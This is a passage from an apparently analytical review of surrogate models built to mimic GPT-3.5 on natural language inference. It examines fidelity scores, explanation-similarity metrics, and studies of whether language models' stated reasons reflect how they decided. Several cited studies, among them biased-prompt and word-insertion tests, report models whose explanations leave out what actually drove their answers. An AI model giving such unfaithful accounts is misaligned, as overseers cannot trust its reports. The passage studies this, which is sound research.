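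The published kappas are above zero, but they don't show that either SSM resembles GPT-3.5 beyond getting some of the same answers right. The break-even figures are approximate because GPT-3.5's errors are unevenly spread, leaning toward entailment. Goel and colleagues designed the formula for multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options is arbitrary, and they describe an adaptation for tasks with fixed labels.

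### Two surrogates with higher fidelity

Other researchers have built surrogates that match their target models much more often than the SSMs match GPT-3.5. Two recent examples show how much the match rate depends on what the surrogate is given.

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) studied open models that answer whether a statement is true or false. Each layer of such a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Chen and colleagues took the hidden states for the last few tokens and used the model's own output step to convert each into a leaning toward "True" or "False". They treated these leanings as arguments that support or attack one another. Their surrogate combines the arguments from left to right within each layer, then from the lower layers to the higher ones, to produce its answer.

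This surrogate requires no training. Across six sets of 500 questions, it agreed with Llama-2-13B on 96.6% of the answers, with Mistral-7B on 92.4% and with Llama-3.1-8B on 83.6%. But it starts from the target model's intermediate results, some computed just before the answer. Chen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method that reads only one late hidden state. It agreed with Mistral-7B on 97.2% of the answers and with Llama-3.1-8B on 87.0%, beating the full debate on both, and was only slightly worse on Llama-2-13B. They argue that a single state copies the model's answers without representing its structure. Even if so, the debate's high agreement is not evidence for its structure, because a method without that structure does about as well.

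In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the step that converts hidden states into leanings with a version trained to predict the model's final output. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement rose from 86.6% to 93.2%. However, detection of false answers from the pattern of arguments fell from 0.87 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) trained the other surrogate, ProtoSurE, to reproduce 2,000 labels collected from the target language model for each task. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and compares each with a set of learned prototypes. It shows these prototypes to the reader as typical sentences from the training data. In a hotel review, "The room was spotless" might closely match a prototype about cleanliness that counts toward a positive label. ProtoSurE adds up these contributions to choose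 the label. Wei and colleagues published the method at the AAAI conference in March 2026 as *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*.

In the 2025 version, ProtoSurE agreed with four open language models on 89.6% of labels on average, ranging from 70.2% to 98.7%. The tasks were to judge whether film and hotel reviews were positive and to sort encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints into four categories. Wei and colleagues also used the target model's internals to compute how much each word influenced it, and included these scores in training. Leaving the scores out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point, so the method could work nearly as well on a closed model like GPT-3.5.

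ProtoSurE would not suit NLI because it scores each sentence separately and adds the results. Like the network that received only hypotheses, it could not detect whether the two sentences conflict.

| Surrogate | What it was fitted to | Task | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small SSM | Sentence labels, probably human | NLI, three labels | 46.8% and 55.6% |
| Latent debate | Nothing; it reads the target's hidden states | True or false questions | 83.6% to 96.6%, by model |
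| ProtoSurE | The target's own labels and word-influence scores | Sentiment and topic, two or four labels | 89.6% on average |

These percentages can't be used to rank the surrogates, partly because the meaning of a score depends on the number of labels. If both systems use all the labels equally often, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 with two labels, 0.70 with three and 0.73 with four. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since single sentences often show the sentiment of a review, while NLI depends on how two sentences relate. And a surrogate that learned from the target's labels, or that reads its hidden states, has a large advantage over one that learned the task from people.

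Even on one task, the score depends on which inputs the researchers choose. In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) trained two decision trees on each of 92 datasets, one fully grown and one heavily simplified. They compared the trees' answers on real test data and on 1,000 random points spread evenly over the range of possible inputs. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the real data but on less than 30% of the random points. Nobody can sample evenly from all possible sentences, but the choice of inputs still matters for the SSMs. They were scored on simple photo captions that passed Braun and Kunz's filter, and their agreement with GPT-3.5 could be quite different on other sentences.

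### Reference points for a label comparison

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without other scores on the same inputs. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the target's most common answer. For GPT-3.5 this is about 46%, so the large SSM's 46.8% is barely an improvement. Braun and Kunz don't report this baseline, though their kappas partly make up for the omission.

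Chen and colleagues don't report it either, and their results suggest that it matters. On one set of questions, five ways of combining Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states all agreed with the model on exactly 77.0% of the answers. That would happen if all five always gave the same single answer and the model gave that answer 77% of the time. If so, the surrogate learned only which answer the model usually gives to those questions.

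A comparison should also measure how often GPT-3.5 agrees with itself. Repeating the same prompt would show how much its labels vary by chance, and rewording the instruction or choosing different worked examples would show how much they depend on the prompt. Braun and Kunz drew their six examples at random, and another draw might have changed some labels. If it changed 15% of them, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.85 would match GPT-3.5 as often as GPT-3.5 matches itself. Frequent changes would also count against the idea that GPT-3.5 has one fixed way of doing the task. Braun and Kunz report no such test, and because the model has been retired, it could now be done only with outputs saved at the time.

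The last reference point is another language model, given the same pairs and prompt. Its agreement with GPT-3.5 would show how much similarity comes from being a capable language model rather than from any particular decision process. This agreement may well be high, since Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A surrogate with the same level of agreement would match GPT-3.5 no better than an unrelated model does. Anyone with saved GPT-3.5 labels could still measure this baseline with a current model.

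## Comparing the explanations

Two systems can give the same label for different reasons, as the two SSMs did with the men shopping for orange juice. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score transcripts of company earnings calls and justify each score. The models largely agreed on which calls were more positive, with an average correlation of 0.85, but their justifications were only moderately similar.

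Braun and Kunz therefore compared explanations as well as labels. An SSM's explanation shows which phrases it treated as decisive. GPT-3.5's self-explanations support the HGE if they rely on the same phrases and accurately reflect how GPT-3.5 decided. Whether they are accurate is a separate question.

### Getting explanations from GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5's prompt contained the instruction "Classify into entailment, neutral, and contradiction and justify the decision" and six worked examples, which Braun and Kunz took from the e-SNLI training set. They adapted the format from Marasović and colleagues, who had used 50 examples, but Braun and Kunz found that six were enough for a newer model.

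GPT-3.5 gave its label before its explanation, and this order can affect which label a model chooses. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tried both orders on e-SNLI. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, got 59% of the labels right when the label came first and 42% when the explanation came first. Text-davinci-002, the predecessor of the model that Braun and Kunz used, got 69% right with the label first and 76% with the explanation first. How often a surrogate matches GPT-3.5 might therefore also depend on the order.

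The worked examples probably also shaped how GPT-3.5 worded its explanations. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) measured how many two-word sequences models' explanations shared with the prompt. The score was 0.152 with example explanations in the prompt and about 0.09 without them. The example explanations in GPT-3.5's prompt came from e-SNLI. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) notes that e-SNLI's creators found its explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, and listed 28 of them.

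### The human evaluation

Three raters judged the explanations for a random sample of 100 sentence pairs. For each of GPT-3.5's explanations, they recorded which of the ten phrases it mentioned and whether it described a relationship between phrases. They also judged whether the explanation would justify the label if true, and whether it was true. They judged the SSMs' explanations only for truth.

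Braun and Kunz measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two raters. The observed agreement is the proportion of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over the items. The chance level depends on how often the raters used each answer. If a share p of all answers to a yes-or-no question was yes, then

p_e = p² + (1 − p)²

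The last column of the table reverses this calculation to estimate how often two raters gave the same answer.

| Judgement | Yes | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's explanation relates phrases to each other | 84.2% | 0.316 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation supports its label | 96.8% | 0.858 | 99% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation is true | 86.3% | 0.287 | 83% |
| The small SSM's explanation is true | 27.4% | 0.553 | 82% |
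| The large SSM's explanation is true | 21.1% | 0.522 | 84% |

Two raters agreed about as often on whether GPT-3.5's explanations relate phrases as on whether the SSMs' explanations are true. The kappa is much lower for the first question because most answers were yes, so the raters would have agreed 73% of the time by chance. They often disagreed about which explanations do not relate phrases.

The percentages fit a sample of 95 explanations rather than 100, so five items are probably missing. On that basis, the small SSM produced 26 true explanations, the large SSM 20, and GPT-3.5 82. The difference between the two SSMs could easily be chance, but GPT-3.5's lead over both is too large to be chance.

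Braun and Kunz find the 84.2% encouraging, because the HGE also describes GPT-3.5 as relating phrases to each other. But it's hard to explain an NLI label without relating something in one sentence to something in the other, and GPT-3.5 had six human explanations to imitate. The raters also counted relationships outside the five types. If they had judged the human explanations as well, we would know whether 84.2% is unusual.

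The 96.8% figure for supporting the label is also weak evidence of similarity to the SSMs, because a language model can write a fitting explanation for a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett judged that 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations on e-SNLI supported the label it gave, although only 62% of those labels were correct.

Truth also differs from similarity, since an SSM's explanation can be false and still involve the phrases that GPT-3.5 mentioned. Some of the falsehoods come from the templates. The raters' instructions included a second question, whether the SSM's explanation was true given only the extracted phrases. The answers would help separate parsing errors from errors in comparing the phrases, but Braun and Kunz report only one truth score for each SSM.

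### Phrase overlap

The raters' lists of phrases allow a more direct comparison. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, "Grass is not the same as couch" mentions two phrases, the location in the premise and the location in the hypothesis. If GPT-3.5's explanation mentions both locations and the hypothesis's subject, the two explanations share two of three phrases, so their similarity is 0.67.

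The average was 0.384 for the large SSM and 0.423 for the small one. The raters agreed fairly well on which phrases GPT-3.5 mentioned, with a kappa of 0.640. Braun and Kunz don't give a chance level, but we can estimate one. Suppose each system picks two of the ten phrases at random. There are 45 possible pairs, so for any pair that GPT-3.5 picks:

- 28 of the SSM's possible pairs share no phrase with it, for a similarity of 0.
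- 16 share one phrase, for a similarity of 1/3.
- 1 is identical, for a similarity of 1.

The expected similarity is (16 × 1/3 + 1) / 45, or about 0.14. Both SSMs are well above this.

However, ten phrases is the maximum, and many sentence pairs have fewer. "A man exercising" contains only a subject and a verb. If a sentence pair has five phrases in total and each system picks two, the expected similarity rises to 0.30. It also rises if the explanations mention more phrases, to 0.27 when each system picks four of ten. The SSMs' scores could therefore be far above chance or only slightly above it. Anyone with the outputs could check by replacing each SSM's phrases with the same number of random phrases from the same sentences.

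A perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because people also give different reasons for the same label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the human explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reason, such as word meaning, missing information and everyday knowledge. For 61% of the pairs, the three explanations included more than one kind of reason. The phrase overlap between two people's explanations would be a fairer upper reference point for the SSMs, and it can be calculated from e-SNLI.

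Two explanations can also have perfect phrase overlap but different reasoning. In an example from *LiTEx*, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

### Text similarity

Braun and Kunz also compared the wording of the explanations automatically, using three scores. Cosine similarity starts by turning each explanation into a vector, and then measures the angle between the two vectors:

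cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Word-level Jaccard similarity applies the formula for phrase overlap to the sets of words in the two explanations.

The third score, BERTScore, comes from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*. A language model gives each word, or piece of a word, a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the word vectors of a reference text, and y₁, y₂ and so on are those of the text under test, then

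recall = (1 / |x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where |x| is the number of words in the reference. Precision does the same in the other direction, and the final score is their F1. BERTScore can therefore give credit for a paraphrase such as "exercising" for "working out", which word-level Jaccard misses.

The table shows the average similarity of each set of explanations to GPT-3.5's.

| Explanations | Cosine | Word-level Jaccard | BERTScore |
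|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.808 | 0.277 | 0.604 |
| Small SSM | 0.779 | 0.196 | 0.463 |
| Large SSM | 0.771 | 0.182 | 0.455 |

All three scores rank the explanations in the same order, but the cosine scores are close together. The human explanations' cosine score is just 0.037 higher than the large SSM's, even though the raters found only about a fifth of the large SSM's explanations true.

Cosine similarity is high throughout because all the explanations for a sentence pair are about the same things. Any explanation of the grass and couch example is likely to mention a woman, grass, a couch or dogs, whichever label it supports. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity between text vectors mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. This is a serious problem for NLI, where "not" can be the only difference between an explanation for entailment and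 one for contradiction.

Word-level Jaccard has the same problem. "Grass is not the same as couch" and "The woman cannot be on the grass and on the couch at the same time" give much the same reason but share only 4 of their 14 distinct words, for a score of 0.29. "Grass is the same as couch" means the opposite of the first sentence but scores 0.86 against it.

Two explanations can cite the same evidence for opposite conclusions. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, one model gave a Best Buy earnings call a political-risk score of 0.75 because management had discussed tariffs. Another model gave the call a score of 0, though its explanation also mentioned the tariff discussion.

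BERTScore gives high raw scores even to unrelated sentences. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues correct for this by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescaling each score s to (s − b) / (1 − b). In the documentation for their software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, one example scores 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Braun and Kunz's scores are far below this baseline, so they probably rescaled them. If they used the same settings, the raw scores would be about 0.93 for the human explanations and 0.91 for both SSMs.

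Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* how misleading raw scores can be. They study systems that try to reconstruct the speech a person is hearing from recordings of brain activity. A fixed output of "the the" received a BERTScore of 0.87, higher than the score of about 0.84 reported for a real system.

Even a rescaled BERTScore may be a poor measure of a reason's quality. *e-ViL* (2021) collected human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models had written about images, and compared them with automatic scores. BERTScore was one of the two scores that correlated best with the ratings, but the highest correlation was only 0.293. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), the wording of e-SNLI explanations varies so much that researchers usually compare 50 to 100 of them by hand. Automatic scores are still used, for example in *Enhancing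 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses BERTScore to compare generated explanations with human ones from e-SNLI.

### Controls for topic, style and label

To get a baseline for all three text scores, we could pair each of GPT-3.5's explanations with the SSM's explanation for a different sentence pair and recalculate the average similarity. Any similarity that remains comes from style and from words that most NLI explanations use. If the baseline is s₀, the adjusted score is (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), as in BERTScore's rescaling. The small SSM's cosine of 0.779 would become 0.26 if s₀ were 0.70 but only 0.04 if s₀ were 0.77, so we need s₀ to tell how much of the similarity is specific to the sentence pair.

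*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies this control to a system that matches written reasons to one of eight claims. Shuffling the reasons reduced its accuracy to roughly chance (one in eight), which indicates that the system had been using their content. For the SSMs, shuffling only among pairs with the same label would be best, because the explanations' wording depends so much on the label.

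Shuffling also removes the shared topic, so an SSM could beat the shuffled score just by mentioning things from the sentence pair, such as the woman and the dogs. A stricter baseline would fill the SSM's template with random phrases from the same pair, as in "Woman is not the same as dogs". An SSM that beats this baseline must be choosing some of the same phrases as GPT-3.5.

Style is a separate problem. It favors the human explanations because GPT-3.5 had examples of them in its prompt, while the SSMs could write only in templates. To remove this advantage, a person who cannot see the SSM's output could rewrite GPT-3.5's explanations in the same templates. The long sentence about the woman would become "Grass is not the same as couch". Researchers could then check directly whether the two systems chose the same template and phrases.

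That would be better than calculating BERTScore on the rewritten sentences. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) found that the score is less sensitive to small errors when two texts have similar wording or style, and sentences from the same template are very similar in both. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations will not fit any template. They should count as mismatches, because leaving them out would hide cases where the HGE may be wrong.

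The published averages also include sentence pairs on which the two systems gave different labels. An explanation for entailment should differ from one for contradiction, so these pairs lower the similarity score because of a disagreement already reflected in the fidelity score. They make up more than half of the pairs for the large SSM, but about a fifth for the human explanations.

This difference alone could produce the cosine results. Suppose the average cosine is 0.83 when the labels match and 0.72 when they don't, no matter who wrote the explanation. The overall averages would then be 0.81 for the human explanations, 0.78 for the small SSM's and 0.77 for the large SSM's, which match the published figures to two decimal places. I chose the two values to fit those figures, so this doesn't show that the labels are responsible, but we can't rule it out from the published averages.

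The solution is to score only the pairs on which the labels agree. In her thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu assessed models' explanations only on the pairs they had labeled correctly. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) similarly reports cosine similarity separately for cases where a model and a person gave the same score and cases where their scores differed by one point.

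A fair comparison of the two SSMs should include only pairs on which both agree with GPT-3.5. Given the large SSM's fidelity, at most about 45 of the 95 rated explanations would qualify, which is probably too few to tell the SSMs apart. The automatic comparisons don't need raters, so they could use every qualifying pair in the development set for which GPT-3.5's output is still available.

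## Whether a model's stated reasons are evidence of how it decided

If GPT-3.5's explanations don't reflect how it reached its labels, comparing them with the SSMs' explanations doesn't test whether the models decide alike. Braun and Kunz call the faithfulness of such explanations "at best uncertain", yet they use them as the standard for judging the SSMs.

Suppose GPT-3.5 used the "sleeping" shortcut on the example of the man inspecting a uniform, but its explanation was that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep. If a surrogate used the same shortcut, an accurate account of its process would not match GPT-3.5's explanation. A surrogate that compared the two verbs would match the explanation well, even though GPT-3.5 used a different process.

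*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, which requires the model to write the explanation before the answer. It is explanatorily faithful if it describes what determined the answer, which is possible even when the explanation is written afterwards. GPT-3.5 wrote its label first, so its explanations could be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

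Nobody can directly check whether a model's stated reasons match how it decided. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), point out that the process behind a language model's answer is usually unknown. They argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanations fit its other outputs, so passing one doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model decided.

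Checking whether an explanation is true doesn't show whether it reflects how the model decided. Ye and Durrett gave GPT-3 a passage in which Richard is a governor, Nicholas is a musician, Matthew calls Richard and Tiffany calls Nicholas. Asked who calls a governor, GPT-3 answered "Tiffany" and explained that Nicholas is a governor. This false explanation would accurately describe the model's mistake if it had mixed up the two men's jobs, but not if it had chosen Tiffany for some other reason.

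### Biased prompts and inserted words

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features to GPT-3.5's prompts that biased the model toward a particular answer, then checked whether its explanations mentioned those features. According to Braun and Kunz, the features strongly affected the answers but never appeared in the explanations.

Turpin and colleagues' results are evidence that GPT-3.5 could give an explanation that left out what decided its answer. We can't tell from these results how often that happened on ordinary sentence pairs, because the researchers planted the biases. They also studied explanations written before the answer, not after it.

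In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) developed a test that needs no planted bias and applied it to NLI. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to produce labels and explanations for e-SNLI. They then searched for words that changed the model's label when inserted into a sentence pair. If the new explanation didn't mention the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

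In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral. When Atanasova and colleagues changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model's answer became contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention the color.

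Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and also words suggested by a second network. Across four versions of the explaining model, they could change the label on 61% to 67% of the e-SNLI test pairs. On 31% to 37% of all pairs, they found an insertion that changed the label without appearing in the explanation.

These figures don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. The test made many attempts on each pair and counted the pair if it found a single omission, so trying more words could raise the figures. The test also misses any unfaithfulness that inserted words don't reveal. An inserted word might also change the label indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the sentence, and an explanation that mentioned only that part could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare but did not check.

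Their other test is closer to Braun and Kunz's hypothesis. It gives the model the two statements that an explanation relates, as a new premise and hypothesis. In one example, the model answered neutral and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered entailment, so the relation it had cited was not enough to produce its original label.

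Atanasova and colleagues could build such a pair for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test set, and the label changed for roughly a fifth of those pairs. Applying this test to GPT-3.5 would have shown whether the relations in its explanations were enough to produce its labels. Braun and Kunz's HGE has a similar requirement for relations between phrases.

### Taking account of probabilities

Siegel and colleagues identified two flaws in the word-insertion test. A model could pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would then include every inserted word. The test also ignores any change in the model's probabilities that leaves the top label the same, so a shift from 1% to 49% may not count even though a shift from 49% to 51% can.

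Their version measures how far an insertion moves the probabilities, using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over the labels. Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and an insertion changes them to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The distance is ½(0.05 + 0.55 + 0.60) = 0.60. Siegel and colleagues then calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole input in every explanation no longer raises the score, because a high score requires mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones.

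They tested three sizes of Llama-2, an open language model, using 20 worked examples with human explanations. The table gives the e-SNLI results. "Omitted" is the share of label-changing words that the explanation left out.

| Model | Label first: omitted | Label first: correlation | Explanation first: omitted | Explanation first: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 43.5% | 0.141 |
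| Llama-2 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| Llama-2 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 37.2% | 0.304 |

The label-first results are the closest available comparison for Braun and Kunz's setup, with the same task, order and kind of examples. All the correlations are positive, so the explanations carry some information about what influenced the label. The highest correlation is modest, but even a model that mentioned exactly the influential words would usually score below 1, because a mention is yes or no while a distance can take many values.

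Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended this work to 75 models and again included the e-SNLI dataset. Larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations on every measure, but a large model could still give a very unfaithful one. In one example, the premise is that an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. Calling the building "grayish" moved 93.8% of the probability to entailment, but the explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

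The worked examples in Braun and Kunz's prompt include people's justifications for their labels, so GPT-3.5's explanations may partly reflect those justifications. Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study also suggests why this is a problem. If people and language models solve a task differently, explanations that imitate human ones may reveal little about how the model decided.

Inserting adjectives and adverbs tests only a small part of an explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) compares how much each concept in the input affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered. For the woman on the grass, this would mean changing the location, the woman and the dogs separately. If only the location affected the label, faithful explanations would mention the location often and the dogs rarely. This test would have identified the phrases an SSM should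 select.

### Predicting a model's behavior from its explanations

If an explanation reveals a model's criteria, it should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 paper on counterfactual simulatability, tested this on GPT-4 and a GPT-3.5 model. On yes-or-no questions, people's predictions based on the explanations matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more plausible were no better for making predictions. This limits what we can learn about how GPT-3.5 decides from Braun and Kunz's raters, who judged whether its explanations were true.

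An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would predict with no explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference an explanation makes. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions and explain their answers. Five language models, several of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to an altered question, once from its original answer alone and once from its original answer and explanation.

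The 7,000 altered inputs came from seven datasets on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a question might describe a patient and ask whether he has heart disease, and the altered version might describe a similar patient of a different age. Mayne and colleagues chose real records that differed in at most two features, because inserting random words often produces unnatural text.

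Their measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracies with and without the explanation. Suppose they predict 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means they made 30% fewer errors with explanations. An improvement from 90 to 93 correct answers would give the same score.

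All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, with unadjusted gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations therefore contained useful information, but the predictors still made most of their original errors. Random variation in the models' answers explains only some of these remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

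But an explanation can help with prediction without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family was 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

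This result has at least two possible interpretations. The models may decide on similar grounds, so one model's reasons also describe another's. Or any sensible reason for an answer may help a predictor, whether or not the model used that reason. The small advantage of a model's own explanations over another model's is clearer evidence of self-knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

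The average gain also varied by topic, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. None of the seven datasets involves NLI, so we can't infer from these figures what to expect from GPT-3.5's explanations of sentence pairs.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations made a weaker language model's predictions about 30 percentage points more accurate and a stronger one's about 15 points more accurate. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. People may benefit much less than these language models did.

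Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that may well be due to chance. Their average confidence that they understood the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested self-knowledge more directly. They asked a model to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change its answer, and then classify the edited text. They counted the edit as faithful if the answer changed.

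Ten open models were tested on e-SNLI, with the labels reduced to entailment or no entailment. In the Llama 3 family, the success rate rose from 22% for the smallest model to 87% for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose from 53% to 94%.

This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. A model that is good at NLI can write an edit that would change almost any competent reader's label, and the edit will probably change the model's own label too. Larger models could therefore succeed because they understand the task better, not because they know more about how they decide. Having one model write the edits for another would help separate these two possibilities, much as Mayne and colleagues did by exchanging explanations between models.

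Kalyvas and colleagues also tried first asking the model for a rationale, meaning the words that had caused its answer, and then having it edit only those words. On e-SNLI, this made the edits from nine of the ten models overlap more with the words that people had highlighted. They conclude that asking for a rationale makes edits look more human but makes them less faithful. Their e-SNLI results support only the first part of that conclusion, because the success rate fell in five models and rose in the other five, compared with simply asking for an edit.

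A prompt can make a model's stated reasons look more human without making them more faithful to how it decided, and Braun and Kunz's prompt could have had this effect on GPT-3.5.

### LAMP: a surrogate made from stated reasons

A surrogate can also take a model's stated reasons as its inputs. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, a method they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, do this for one text at a time:

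1. Ask the model to classify the text, report a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. Chen, Ko and colleagues combine long lists into five factors.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text, and ask for a new probability. Repeat this many times.
3. Fit a linear equation that predicts the probability from the weights.

The equation is p ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₅w₅, where p is the reported probability, each w is a weight, and each β is the effect of that weight on p. If a film review's "good acting" factor has a β of 0.4, raising its weight by 0.1 raises the predicted probability of a positive label by 0.04. The equation applies only near the original weights, because the probability may not change linearly when the weights change more.

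Chen, Ko and colleagues tested four commercial models on film reviews, hate speech and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Equations using the weights accounted for 16% to 42% of the variation in the reported probabilities, and the highest figure was for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews.

This relationship could arise even if the stated factors had nothing to do with the original answer. The new prompt includes the changed weights, so a model given a higher weight for good acting can raise its probability to match, just as it would follow any other instruction.

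To address this, Chen, Ko and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text to reflect the new weights. In one review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The tested model then classified the rewritten text and reported new weights, which the equation used to predict the model's probability. These predictions were generally closer than simple baselines. This is better evidence because the text itself changed, but the model still reports both the weights and the probabilities.

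LAMP can therefore show that a model's stated reasons are consistent with its stated probabilities. Chen, Ko and colleagues warn against using the equation to explain the underlying mechanism. If the stated factors are unfaithful, the surrogate will be too. Braun and Kunz's SSMs avoid this problem because they take their phrases from the sentences, but comparing their explanations with GPT-3.5's reintroduces it.

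Comparing a model's stated reasons with the evidence an independent model uses doesn't settle whether those reasons determined its answer, either. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared explanations from the language model DeepSeek-R1 with the words that simple linear classifiers relied on. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the words that supported its answer when that answer was correct. But its accuracy on news articles was 84.8% after the top supporting words were removed, compared with 85.4% after random words were removed. A model can cite the same evidence as a transparent classifier without depending much on it, so Patil does not treat the overlap as a direct measure of faithfulness.

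### What this means for text-davinci-003

Turpin and colleagues ran their biased prompts on text-davinci-003, but none of the e-SNLI tests described above used that model. The Llama-2 results are a rough guide to how faithful its explanations were. Llama-2 70B labeled 85.5% of e-SNLI pairs correctly when it gave the label first, and GPT-3.5 agreed with 80.7% of the human labels in Braun and Kunz's filtered sample. Since faithfulness tends to rise with accuracy, GPT-3.5's explanations may have been about as faithful as Llama-2 70B's, with a modest positive correlation between what they mentioned and what influenced its labels.

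That estimate could easily be wrong. Unlike the Llama-2 models in that test, GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback, which could have made its explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. The answer would also depend on how faithfulness is measured, because *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of it can disagree substantially about which explanations are best.

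GPT-3.5's explanations are some evidence of how it decided, but we don't know how strong. The SSMs' low similarity scores may partly reflect explanations that don't match how GPT-3.5 decided. Suppose GPT-3.5 mentioned the phrases that decided its label on 60% of pairs and unrelated phrases on the rest. An SSM that reproduced its process perfectly would then match its explanations on only about 60% of pairs, apart from accidental overlap.

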